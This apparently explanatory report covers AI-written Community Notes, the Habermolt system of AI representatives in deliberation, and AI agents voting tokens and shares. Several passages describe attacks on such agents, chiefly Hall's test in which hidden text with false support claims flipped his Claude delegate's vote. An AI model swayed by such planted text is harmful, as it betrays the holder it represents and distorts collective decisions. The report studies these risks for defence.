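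Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on the comparison. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status, against 8.9% of human notes. But AI writers choose from posts that readers have already questioned, while people may write about anything, including a great deal of cryptocurrency spam. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared notes by their own AI writer with human notes on the same posts. The human notes did better, with 18.02% reaching helpful status against 13.07% of the AI notes.

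That comparison is not fair either, because where a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings to the AI's 22. Li and Bakker therefore looked at how individuals rated the notes, on a scale from 0 to 1. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human ones with politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher with right-leaning raters. When they recomputed the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI average was 0.21 and the human average 0.18. The AI notes' small lead in reaching helpful status was not statistically significant in this group. This AI writer therefore seems to write notes that people like somewhat better, but by much less than R Street's twofold difference suggests.

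Quality also varies between operators. In R Street's data, 68.5% of human notes that got a verdict were found helpful. The rate was above 86% for each of the seven busiest AI accounts, but 31.6% and 46.2% for two smaller ones.

At first, AI notes took about as long as human notes to get a verdict. In the period R Street studied, the median was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that was not statistically significant. Writers with access to the larger feeds can respond sooner, because a post typically reaches the largest feed about three hours after publication and the smallest after ten. By June, the Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where another writer had also proposed a note. Speed matters because notes often appear after a post's most viral stage, according to a May 2026 study in *Nature Communications* reported by Engadget.

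X has not changed the human-only rating rule, and Miller and colleagues still describe contributors' ratings as the only route to public display. But the boundary between human and AI writing has become less clear. In 2026 X began testing collaborative notes, in which a user requests a note, an AI drafts it, and contributors refine it through ratings and suggestions (Social Media Today, *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that only 1.8% of these reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. This may be weak evidence against joint writing. The median collaborative note had only five raters, and about three quarters of the posts involved had no other kind of note, so many of the posts may have interested few people.

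### The raters' workload

Most notes, whether written by people or AI, stay undecided. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of being shown, however good they were. The other 46% had ten or more ratings, but the raters still did not agree, and more raters might not resolve these notes.

AI writers have not made this worse in the way Li and colleagues feared. R Street calculated that raters supplied 304 ratings for every successful AI note and 908 for every successful human note. In June, the Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes but received only 22% of all ratings. The quota gives every operator a reason to be selective, and the Community Writer also has several filters. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, others reject weak drafts, and the last checks incoming ratings every minute and withdraws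 notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

People still do all the rating, but software now determines much of what they can rate. In the largest feed, the first filter discards 83% of posts before the AI writes anything. This first filter reduces the feed's coverage of posts on which people wrote a successful note from 73.4% to 55.8%, a loss of about a quarter. Some of the dropped posts get another chance if more readers question them, because they then move to smaller feeds, where the filter lets more posts through or, in the smallest feed, is switched off. People can also write notes on the dropped posts, as they did in these cases, so the loss is tolerable as long as enough people keep writing.

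Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours, found that the quota also influences what operators write about. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, published in Agents of Influence, she describes building an AI writer for claims about US elections. Raters often rejected its notes on partisan subjects, which threatened its quota, so it began covering health as well. Its notes on harmless questions such as the causes of body odour did well, but those saying that COVID vaccines are safe did not. An operator who wants to keep a high quota is therefore better off avoiding the disputes where a correction might matter most.

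### Helpful notes and accurate notes

The success rates above measure whether people approved of a note, not whether it was accurate. A 2024 study, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it was published before AI writers arrived.

The scoring model protects readers from notes that only one camp believes, but much less from mistakes that both camps find plausible. If the AI writer attributes the airport photograph to the wrong flood, in neutral language and with a respectable link, raters on the left and right may both approve the note. It would then have the same pattern of ratings as Note B in the table.

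The Community Writer operates under conditions close to those for Li and colleagues' first risk. SpaceXAI trained one of its two writing models on what people had previously found helpful. Each model can produce up to three drafts, and before raters see a note, ClaimOpinion picks the draft that people are most likely to approve. Images have a useful safeguard, since another model compares screenshots of the post and the source, and a claim that a picture is old must link to exactly the same picture. This check is less decisive for a claim about what a statistic means.

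Li and Bakker found that raters considered the AI's notes more neutral and better sourced. The notes may have been better, or they may have had the features people use as a shortcut for judging accuracy. An independent check of a random sample of published AI notes would help distinguish these explanations.

Accurate notes can also fail to reach helpful status. DiResta describes a false claim that the politician James Talarico had been admitted to a mental institution. Contributors proposed over a hundred notes on the biggest posts about it, and only about 2% had reached helpful status when she checked. Readers can therefore infer very little about a disputed claim from the absence of a note.

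### Raters who ask an AI

The division of labour also assumes that human ratings reflect human judgment. Li and colleagues want platforms to verify that each rating account belongs to a different person. This would stop an operator from running many fake raters, but a real person could still paste a note into a chatbot and copy its answer. X's public data identifies AI writers by how their accounts enrolled. It records ratings but not how raters reached them, so it can't show how many raters rely on a chatbot.

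Some raters probably use AI, since people ask Grok about posts often enough that X treats these requests as a sign that a note is needed. This would matter most for notes by the Community Writer, which is built on Grok. A rater who asked Grok to check such a note would be using a system closely related to the one that wrote it, and both could easily make the same mistake. Her approval would then count as an independent human judgment even though it relied on Grok.

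AI assistance need not have this effect. Li and colleagues suggest giving raters two AI systems, one to attack a note and one to defend it, to expose weak sources and missing evidence. The rater would then decide between their arguments. This is a proposal for research, and it would help only if the two systems did not miss the same problems.

### Who answers for a false note

Suppose the airport photograph was taken this morning, so the AI note calling it old was wrong. The note has embarrassed the photographer in front of a million readers, and she wants someone to explain the error.

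The raters made the decision, but each was a volunteer who supplied only a small part of it and may have spent a few seconds on the note. They are at some risk of becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The phrase "humans still in charge" accurately describes the voting rule, but it also directs blame towards people who did not write the note, choose its sources or design the scoring.

The operator is a better candidate because it registered the account, accepted the terms and can change or stop the system. But R Street noted that X had not published who operates the AI accounts, so the photographer may not know whom to ask. SpaceXAI does list the accounts that the Community Writer uses. Another problem is that the penalties depend on ratings rather than accuracy. An operator loses quota when people rate its notes unhelpful, but gains quota when people like a false note.

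SpaceXAI was the operator for about half of the notes shown in June 2026. Its Community Writer goes through the same admission test and quotas as other AI writers and uses only the public interface. But the team that described the Community Writer also works on Community Notes itself, so the photographer would be complaining about these notes to the organisation that runs the whole process. That organisation has published its code, which helps outsiders find out how a note came about, but the rules that Miller and colleagues describe do not oblige it to give the photographer an explanation.

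DiResta approves every note herself before her AI submits it, because the system is still unreliable. If a note is false, she has read it and can explain why she approved it. The Community Writer's software chooses the post, writes the note and submits it, so the raters are the first people to read it.

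## Habermolt: AI representatives that deliberate for absent people

The Habermas Machine, the DeepMind system that Zaghouani's blueprint responds to, mediates between people who take part themselves. In the original experiments, groups of up to five people each wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the drafts that did best. Participants then ranked these drafts, criticised the winner in writing and ranked a set of revised versions. According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), participants often changed their views and moved towards a shared position.

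A wrong prediction does limited damage in this design. If the second model misjudges a person's preferences, she gets a worse choice of drafts but still ranks them herself. Habermolt, a public website that Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built in 2026, removes that check. Its AI representatives write a person's opinion, propose group statements and rank them while she is away, and she may not know the discussion is taking place. The agent has the right to propose, argue and vote on her behalf, and she keeps the right to correct it afterwards.

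### From interview to consensus statement

An agent on Habermolt starts by chatting with its user. It has instructions to ask one question at a time and to save anything important about the user's values to a "memory", a plain text document that it consults in every later deliberation. These questions already affect the result. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a parent considering a ban on social media for under-15s. She leans towards the ban when the agent asks how much she worries about children's mental health online, and against it when the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

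The user chooses how often the agent looks for new deliberations. Each time, it reviews the open ones and joins those where it judges that its memory contains enough about her. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it interviews her about that topic before joining. Users can instead connect their own agent to the site, running on a different language model.

After joining, the agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences. The instructions require a clear claim in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second. They forbid "however" and other hedging phrases, because the designers wanted the user's position rather than a balanced summary. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent should write that it has no clear position.

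The agent can read everyone's opinions, and it may propose a consensus statement if it thinks an important position is missing. It then ranks all the proposed statements from best to worst for its user. Habermolt combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others wins outright. If there is no such statement, the method compares chains of victories, and each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. For example, suppose that among nine agents, A beats B by 7–2, B beats C by 6–3, and C beats A by 5–4. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, and C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A wins.

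Deliberations have no rounds or automatic end, so new statements can arrive after some agents have ranked the old ones. The platform puts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking and recounts. Its designers consider this an unbiased starting position, which agents can adjust later. Until they do, the count includes preferences that no person or agent has expressed.

A user can open a page that shows what her agent wrote. She can edit the opinion, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it, and change the memory and the ranking. The platform then recounts. A weekly email points out one action that she has not reviewed. Another language model picks this action by comparing the agent's actions with the stored memory and estimating how likely each is to misrepresent her.

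### What happened in use

When *Habermolt* appeared in May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. That is about 15 opinions per agent, probably more than most people would have written themselves.

It is less clear whether the agents' opinions matched those of the people they represented. The designers did not test this directly by asking people for their own opinions and comparing them with what their agents wrote. They measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, reasoning that agents that reflect different people should produce different texts. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase,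 "Technical safety governance is", although all but one of the agents had a substantial memory to work from.

More information about the user did not help, as agents with longer memories wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). A wider range of models did not help either, since agents that people ran themselves scored 0.747. The designers suspect that the opinions reflect the models' own default views. This is plausible, but only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views.

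Only 8 of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Low and Duys suspect that people don't check when the outcome won't affect their lives.

The recorded complaints show what agents get wrong. Users changed "essential" to "supporting" and "always" to "generally", and restored parts of their view that the agent had left out. One user, whose agent had argued for a world government, objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point about the Soviet Union in its rewrite but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up. There were only 15 complaints, and about half followed an email that pointed users to risky cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common the errors are.

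A correction usually updates the agent's memory, which improves later opinions, but it does not change similar opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere. The user would have to find and fix each one, so a misunderstanding takes more work to correct when the agent has done more on her behalf.

The winning statements also tended to be bland. The designers compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten deliberations. Two AI judges decided whether each agent's user would prefer the result to a baseline statement, which a language model had written from all the opinions in a single step. The judges also rated how ready each statement was to put into practice, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

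| Method | Preferred to baseline: GPT judge | Preferred to baseline: Claude judge | Readiness: GPT judge | Readiness: Claude judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habermolt's own process | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model, baseline | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

A score of 2 means that a statement gives a direction without saying who should act. The designers conclude that a statement can't be both representative and practical, because a specific proposal gives more people something to reject. The GPT judge's scores fit this conclusion well, but the Claude judge's fit it much less well, since it rated the specific statement above the baseline 87% of the time. No people judged the statements, so the size of the trade-off is still uncertain.

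### A condition that goes missing

Suppose a residents' association with nine members uses Habermolt to decide what it wants the council to do with the high street. One member, Nadia, tells her agent that she supports a bus lane only if the disabled parking stays. The agents propose three statements: (A) add a bus lane, (B) add a bus lane and keep the disabled parking, and (C) leave the street alone. If every agent represented its user correctly, the agents would rank the statements as follows.

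| Residents | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four | A | B | C |
| Two | B | A | C |
| Nadia | B | C | A |
| Two | C | B | A |

B would beat A by 5–4 and C by 7–2, so the association would ask for the bus lane and the parking. But Nadia's agent writes, "The high street should have a bus lane. It would make journeys more reliable." The agent then ranks the statements A, B, C, and A beats B by 5–4 and C by 7–2. The association adopts A, the result Nadia wanted least, and she counts as supporting it.

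A model instructed not to hedge could easily mistake a condition for a hedge, although Habermolt's instructions don't require this. "The bus lane should go ahead only if the disabled parking stays" is a clear claim that contains a condition but no hedge. Complaints from real users include both overstated claims and missing considerations.

Nadia could first catch the error at the end of the interview, if the agent read back what it had saved and asked whether anything would change her mind. The current site lets her inspect the memory but doesn't require her to approve it. She could also catch the error later, if the agent showed her the opinion before it counted. Reviewing it would take a minute, but waiting for her review would remove much of the benefit of an agent that can act while she is busy.

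The weekly email might reveal the omission later, depending on whether the agent saved the condition to memory. The model that checks for misrepresentation compares the opinion with the memory, so if the condition was never saved, the two match and the opinion looks safe. Even if the condition was saved, the email highlights only one action, and Nadia's agent may have taken several that week.

The other residents are unlikely to notice, because the opinion they can read is a reasonable one for Nadia to hold. Labelling it as AI-written would give them no new information, since agents write all the opinions. A more useful label would show whether she had reviewed the opinion, and whether it came from an interview on the topic or from general memory.

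The timing of statement B could distort the result even if all the agents were faithful. If B arrived after the agents had ranked A and C, the platform would place B between A and C in every ranking. The two residents whose true order is B, A, C would then count as preferring A to B. A would lead B by 6–3 until the agents ranked the statements again.

Nadia owes the association honest answers in the interview, and a correction once she knows about the mistake. Expecting much more would be unfair. A rule that treats her silence as approval would put her close to Elish's moral crumple zone, since she would take the blame for an opinion she had never seen. Such a rule would probably also catch few mistakes, given the figure of 8 users in 91.

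The people who run Habermolt are the operator here, and they can change the instructions, add a question about conditions and trace which opinions came from a faulty memory. They owe Nadia an explanation of how the condition disappeared and a correction in every affected deliberation. If Nadia runs her own agent, she is its operator and is responsible for more of this, although Habermolt still controls the counting. The association chose to rely on the statement, so it owes its members a chance to object before it writes to the council, and a new count if a member shows that her agent misreported her views.

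### A controlled test of AI representatives

Habermolt's users chose to join, and nobody compared their experience with an alternative. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran such a comparison with 746 Americans, who each went through three processes in random order. In each process, participants divided a budget on an AI topic between four priorities. For AI and jobs, the priorities included a universal basic income and legal protection for human work.

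| Process | What the participant did | Mean satisfaction (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct discussion | Argued in a group with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| AI representative | Answered an agent's questions, after which it argued for them in a group of agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Answered questions from an AI that then wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants preferred representing themselves, but they liked having a representative better than leaving everything to one AI. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. Their other two satisfaction measures give lower figures, about 58% when participants compared the three processes at the end and 40% from ratings during the discussions. Representatives closed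 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference from direct discussion was not statistically significant.

Direct discussion meant talking to AI agents, so the study did not compare AI representatives with a meeting of people. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer representatives or a meeting of people.

They also generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. This is better evidence of fidelity than Habermolt has, but the conditions were easier. Each agent had just interviewed its principal about the topic under discussion, and participants rated the process after each round, while they could still remember what they had told their agent. A Habermolt agent that joins a debate on bus lanes may have to rely on a months-old conversation about something else.

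The agents' instructions would also have made Nadia's case less likely. An agent may not attribute a view to someone who has not expressed it, or accept or reject a proposal on that person's behalf. It may only say what the person would probably think. This keeps prediction separate from approval in the discussion, although the participants did not approve the final budget either. Another AI, the Policy Writer, drafted it and decided the final version.

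The study did not measure whether agents drifted towards the model's own views, but it cites Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024), who found that agents with assigned political positions did so during a debate. One suggestive preliminary experiment ran 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, with only simulated people as participants. Of the final policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own group's policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups they had not joined. Much of the apparent success in representation may therefore have been agreement that was already there. The budget task was partly a response to this, because money for one priority has to come from another.

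Anthis and colleagues also tested what gives an agent influence, again with simulated people. They measured how close the group's budget came to the one a person wanted:

*similarity = 100 − ½ × sum over the four priorities of |person's percentage − group's percentage|*

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chooses 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90. In 6,000 discussions among agents built on Google's Gemini models, the average similarity between a person's preferred split and the group's choice was 75.0 when her agent was in the group and 68.8 when it wasn't. Having a representative therefore raised similarity by about 6 points.

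Some of that influence depended on how the agent behaved. Each step down a ten-point cooperativeness scale added 0.34 points, so the least cooperative agents gained about 3 points over the most cooperative, half the benefit of being represented at all. Writing longer messages, speaking later in each round and stating the person's preferred percentages also increased influence. In a separate experiment with models from five companies, agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those built on Mistral Large had the least.

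These effects are a problem for political equality. Two residents with equally strong views could get different results because one wrote a better prompt or paid for a better model. If everyone learned to make their agents stubborn and long-winded, the advantage might disappear, but the discussion would be worse. Habermolt's ranking system makes this advantage harder to gain, because an agent that writes a long opinion still gets only one ranking. Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could still manipulate the system by sending in several agents, or by telling one agent to take a more extreme position than its user holds.

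### Prediction and consent

The case for AI representatives is that ordinary decisions leave out many of the people they affect. Low and Duys give the example of a tenants' committee that approves a rent increase before most tenants hear about it. A citizens' assembly listens more carefully, but it requires a few dozen people to give up several weekends. Using an AI representative takes an interview and perhaps a glance at a weekly email, so people with jobs, children or poor health could have some say in many more decisions.

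The main objection is that a predicted opinion is not consent. A neighbour who knows Nadia well might predict her vote correctly every time and still have no right to cast it. Low and Duys accept that learning someone's preferences does not give an agent a mandate, and that better technical and social arrangements are needed before agents can act responsibly for anyone. They reply that agents should be used for decisions that currently exclude people because including them would cost too much, and should not replace people who already take part.

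Habermolt's users gave general permission when they signed up and set their agent's schedule, and they can withdraw what it wrote. This is more than people get from a "digital twin" that a company builds from their data, which they usually cannot correct. Elected representatives also take positions without asking each voter. People disagree about whether general permission covers a particular opinion that the user has never seen. It seems reasonable that it should if the user has a real chance to notice and correct mistakes, which is why the low rate of revision matters.

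A more accurate agent would not fully answer the objection. As *Habermolt* notes, Jarrett and colleagues (2025) define representation as faithful if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have if the person had taken part herself. Nadia's agent fails this test because her ranking decided the vote. If four more residents had preferred B to A, B would have won regardless of her ranking, and the agent would have passed even though it told everyone that she supported a bus lane without conditions.

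Having an AI representative also compares less favourably with being left out than Low and Duys suggest. Without Nadia or her agent, A and B would have tied 4–4, and the association would have had a reason to keep talking. Her agent broke the tie in favour of the statement she liked least. A bad representative also hides a person's absence by making them appear to have agreed. *Habermolt* itself warns that misrepresentation could distort decisions while creating an appearance of broad participation.

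People who send an agent may also miss the chance to change their minds. Low and Duys worry that people could lose the habit of arguing things through. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after being represented. The small difference is encouraging for people who follow what their agents do, but it is little evidence about people who never look, who could be most of Habermolt's users.

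The objection is weakest when agents only give advice, and stronger when they cast binding votes, as some already do for investors. Groups could also let unreviewed opinions inform the discussion but count only the rankings that people have confirmed. If Nadia had not confirmed hers, the association's 4–4 tie would have remained, and someone could have phoned her.

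## AI representatives that vote for token holders and shareholders

On Habermolt, an agent that misrepresents its user helps produce a misleading statement. An AI representative that votes tokens or shares can help spend money or remove a director, and its votes may take effect without anyone reviewing them.

A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) is a group whose members vote online and whose rules run partly as programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Members usually vote with tokens that they can buy and sell. Under *token-weighted voting*, someone with 500 tokens has five times as many votes as someone with 100. Company shares work in much the same way. A shareholder who will not attend a meeting can authorise someone else to vote on her behalf, which is called *proxy voting*.

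Most small holders do not vote. Turnout in DAOs is often well below 10% of eligible members (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025, *DAO-AI*). Individual American investors vote at a rate of about 30%, compared with 77% for institutions (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). One small holding rarely changes a result, so reading a long proposal is hardly worth the holder's time, but an AI representative could read it for them.

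### From written preferences to a signed vote

Suppose Ines holds 100 tokens in a DAO that runs a lending service. She tells her AI agent that she wants large reserves and opposes grants to anyone who doesn't publish accounts. When someone proposes spending part of the treasury on marketing, the agent reads the proposal, the forum discussion and the results of similar proposals. It then picks an option and writes down its reason.

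So far, Ines has only received advice. The recommendation becomes a vote when someone signs it with a cryptographic key that controls her voting power. If only Ines has the key, no vote is cast until she signs, but if she has delegated her voting power to the agent, it can sign without her.

A token holder can override her agent only if she learns of its vote before the poll closes and the DAO's rules let her own vote replace it. After the poll closes, a program may carry out the decision automatically. Some DAOs have a grace period in which members can appeal or leave. Without one, a notice sent after the poll closes is too late for her to act on.

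### How often an agent agrees with a DAO

Capponi and colleagues tested how an agent would have voted on more than 3,000 past proposals from eight DAOs, including the lending service Aave and the exchange Uniswap. The agent collected each proposal and its voting record, measured the mood of the forum discussion, tracked how the tally changed and looked up market data. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, then chose an option. It was instructed to maximise the organisation's long-term growth, so unlike Ines's agent, it would not represent a particular member.

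The agent chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Part of that gap arises because the paper averages the two figures differently. The human figure weights all voters with at least five votes equally, while the AI figure weights all proposals equally. The paper breaks the results down by type of proposal to allow a closer comparison. The last row of the table weights both sets of figures by the number of proposals.

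| Type of proposal | Number | People chose the winner | AI chose the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| More options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| More options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |
| All, weighted by number | 3,382 | 88.1% | 92.5% |

The AI's lead falls from 16 points to about four. Most of these votes were also easy to predict, since the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. An agent that simply approved every change might have scored nearly as well, but Capponi and colleagues compare their agent only with people. Their agent matched the result on 54.2% of the 156 proposals where the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power.

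On those contested proposals, an average of 67% of voters chose the same option as the agent, but they held only 45% of the voting power. The agent's choices were therefore closer to those of most voters than to those of the largest holders. This lowers the agent's score when it is measured by agreement with the outcome, although a member with only 100 tokens might consider it an advantage.

The agent could see the running tally, but copying the leading option explains little of the result, because agreement was still 91.7% when the agent had to choose at the start of the vote. However, some of the outcomes may have been in the model's training data, so the agent could have reproduced them without seeing the tally.

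None of this measures whether the votes were good, because an agent that approves a reckless loan gets a perfect score if the DAO approved it too. Capponi and colleagues therefore checked whether token prices rose around the time of each vote. For three of the four types of proposal, prices rose after 46% to 52% of the options the agent backed and 46% to 48% of those the DAOs adopted. They conclude that the agent's choices were economically valid. But the agent and the DAOs chose the same option in more than 90% of cases, so their price results were bound to be similar. For the remaining type, proposals with several options and no change, the figures were 32% for the agent and 47% for the DAOs. A price change within three days is also weak evidence of whether a rule that may govern lending for years is good.

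### Hall's delegate

Someone who wants a proposal to pass can also write it to suit the agents that will read it. The political scientist Andy Hall describes trying this on his own agent in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a statement of his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. He then showed it a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems, which he picked because reasonable people disagree about it. The agent recommended voting no, for reasons Hall recognised as his own.

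Hall then added text to the proposal that the model would read but a person would not notice. The text made false claims about who supported the proposal, and the agent changed its recommendation to yes. He notes that current models often, but not always, detect this kind of tampering.

He also built an agent to imitate Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). ISS and its rival Glass Lewis are the main *proxy advisers*, firms that tell large investors how to vote. The agent agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real proposals, but small changes to its instructions noticeably changed that rate. If Hall chose the instructions by testing them on the same 35 proposals, agreement would probably be lower on new ones.

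The ISS imitation was harder to sway than an agent without those instructions, but Hall still reversed its advice on a proposal about Disney's diversity programmes by adding a visible section that presented the subject as a priority for large investors. He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal. His tests show that these failures can happen, but he ran too few to estimate how often.

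Hall expects campaigns to start testing their proposals on the major models. If three AI systems came to control most proxy votes, he argues, an "algorithmic oligopoly" would replace the two advisers. He wants agents to focus on what a proposal requires and to discount claims about who supports it. He also wants software to warn users when a small wording change would reverse a recommendation. Until then, he would treat AI as one adviser among several, and he does not plan to let his own delegate vote unsupervised again soon.

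### Buterin's proposal and a reply

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal AI agents that would vote in DAOs. They would learn from a member's past actions and vote automatically on her behalf, according to *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch. Buterin aimed to overcome voter apathy and make DAOs less dependent on large token holders.

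Higher turnout among small holders could offset the influence of large ones, although it would not help against someone who owns most of the tokens. It is also hard for an agent to learn members' preferences from their past actions, because the members who most need an agent are those who rarely vote and so have left it the least to learn from.

The reply agrees that low turnout and concentrated power are problems, but it promotes an alternative called BeTrueCore, in which people cast the votes themselves, in secret. AI agents could read material but could not vote or identify voters, and nobody would see any results until the system revealed them all at 20:00. This would protect members from pressure and stop them from following the crowd.

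BeTrueCore would do much less about apathy. It asks each participant to make seven decisions a day, which may take an hour or two, and people who skip DAO votes for lack of time are unlikely to have that long to spare. It would also weight votes by the "quality of ethical judgments" over time, so whoever defined that quality would have great influence. The design exists only on paper, and it is motivated partly by a contested claim that random number generators behave unusually during major world events. The simpler idea of letting AI advise and people vote in secret does not depend on that claim.

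### Representatives for fund investors

People who invest through a mutual fund are further from the vote than Ines, because the fund's manager votes the shares. Some large managers now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI representative instead. It would learn her views from multiple-choice and open questions, and then estimate how likely she would be to approve each proposal. The fund would combine the estimates:

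*estimated support = sum over investors of (share of the fund × probability of approval)*

Suppose three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and their estimated probabilities of approving a proposal are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Weighting each probability by ownership gives estimated support of 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.06, or 63%. If the fund first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, only the largest investor counts as a yes, and support is 50%. Fulay and colleagues allow either method. They also let the fund either split its votes in proportion to support or cast them all with the majority. At 63% support, the fund would cast 37% of its votes against the proposal under the first option and none under the second.

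The representative would report its vote and its reasons to the investor, who could then correct how it represents her views. As described, her correction would improve later votes but not change the one already cast. Fund managers have a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act in their clients' interests, and Fulay and colleagues find it uncertain how such duties apply when an AI votes.

Fulay and colleagues hope that AI representatives could eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study every proposal. That would make mistakes harder to contest, because the operator could answer her complaint about a vote by saying she would have agreed with it had she known more. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking investors to validate these predictions, which would help but would take up some of the time the system is meant to save.

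The proposal is untested. It describes AI representatives as "incorruptible", but Hall's experience makes that claim hard to accept. Someone may be able to mislead such an agent even though nobody can bribe it.

### Who votes when JPMorgan uses Proxy IQ

JPMorgan's asset management business already uses an AI system, Proxy IQ, to advise the people who cast its shareholder votes. Hall describes this as "AI voting for $7 trillion in assets", which overstates both the AI's role and the amount.

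Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs the business, calls the system "Proxy Voting powered by SpectrumIQ". As she writes in *Letter to Shareholders* (2026), it analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings of US companies. Since 1 April 2026, JPMorgan has used only this system, and no outside proxy advisers, for its US votes. The Wall Street Journal saw an internal memo about the plan in January. According to its report, quoted in Romanek's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, the system manages the votes and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, the people who run the funds. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* likewise describes AI that will "assist with" voting.

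People also write the voting guidelines, which a committee at J.P. Morgan Asset Management approves with input from portfolio managers and analysts. The $7 trillion covers all client assets, including bonds and cash. The firm's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) puts equity holdings at about $1.3 trillion worldwide, and Proxy IQ handles only US votes.

People therefore make the final decision, at least formally. With more than 3,000 meetings a year, many in the same few months, managers might approve most recommendations without studying them. Neither Erdoes nor the press reports give a figure for how often managers depart from the AI's advice, so its real influence is unknown.

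Brian Daly, who heads the investment management division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in a speech that advisers may use AI to help them decide how to vote. He added that systems able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). His remarks were not an SEC rule. Still, clients know to hold JPMorgan accountable, because it both operates the system and owes them the fiduciary duty.

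### When agents make the same mistake

Suppose a DAO has 10,000 tokens. People vote 1,500 of them directly, and AI agents vote another 2,000 by default for holders who did nothing. Nobody votes the remaining 6,500. The agents then cast 57% of the votes with 20% of the tokens, and could outvote everyone who voted directly, even if those people all agreed.

Whether that is dangerous depends on what kind of mistakes the agents make. Suppose 60% of the tokens in each group belong to people who favour a proposal. The direct vote is 900–600 in favour, and faithful agents would add 1,200–800, making the total 2,100–1,400. If each agent has a one-in-five chance of misjudging its principal, about 240 yes votes become no and 160 no votes become yes. The proposal still passes, by about 2,020–1,480, because many of the mistakes cancel out.

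Now suppose that one misleading sentence in the proposal turns 400 of the agents' yes votes into no votes. The agents make the same number of mistakes as before, but all in the same direction, and the proposal fails with 1,700 votes for and 1,800 against. This could realistically happen if the agents run on one or two models. Using more models might not be enough, since Habermolt's agents wrote similar opinions even when they ran on different models.

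Shareholders' votes can be correlated without AI. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Daly complains that the recommendations of a few proxy advisers can become "industry-wide fiats". In September 2026, SEC staff cleared programmes at Tesla and Goldman Sachs in which shareholders give standing instructions to vote their shares with the board. Those votes are perfectly correlated by design, but everyone knows in advance how they will be cast, and Goldman's shareholders can still change their vote on any proposal. By contrast, a shared error among AI agents could go unnoticed until after the count.

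Hunter reports that the investor James McRitchie called the approved programmes "blatantly one-sided" and wanted instructions based on shareholders' own priorities, such as climate protection. An AI representative could follow such instructions, but its votes would be harder to predict and check.

### Limiting what agents can decide

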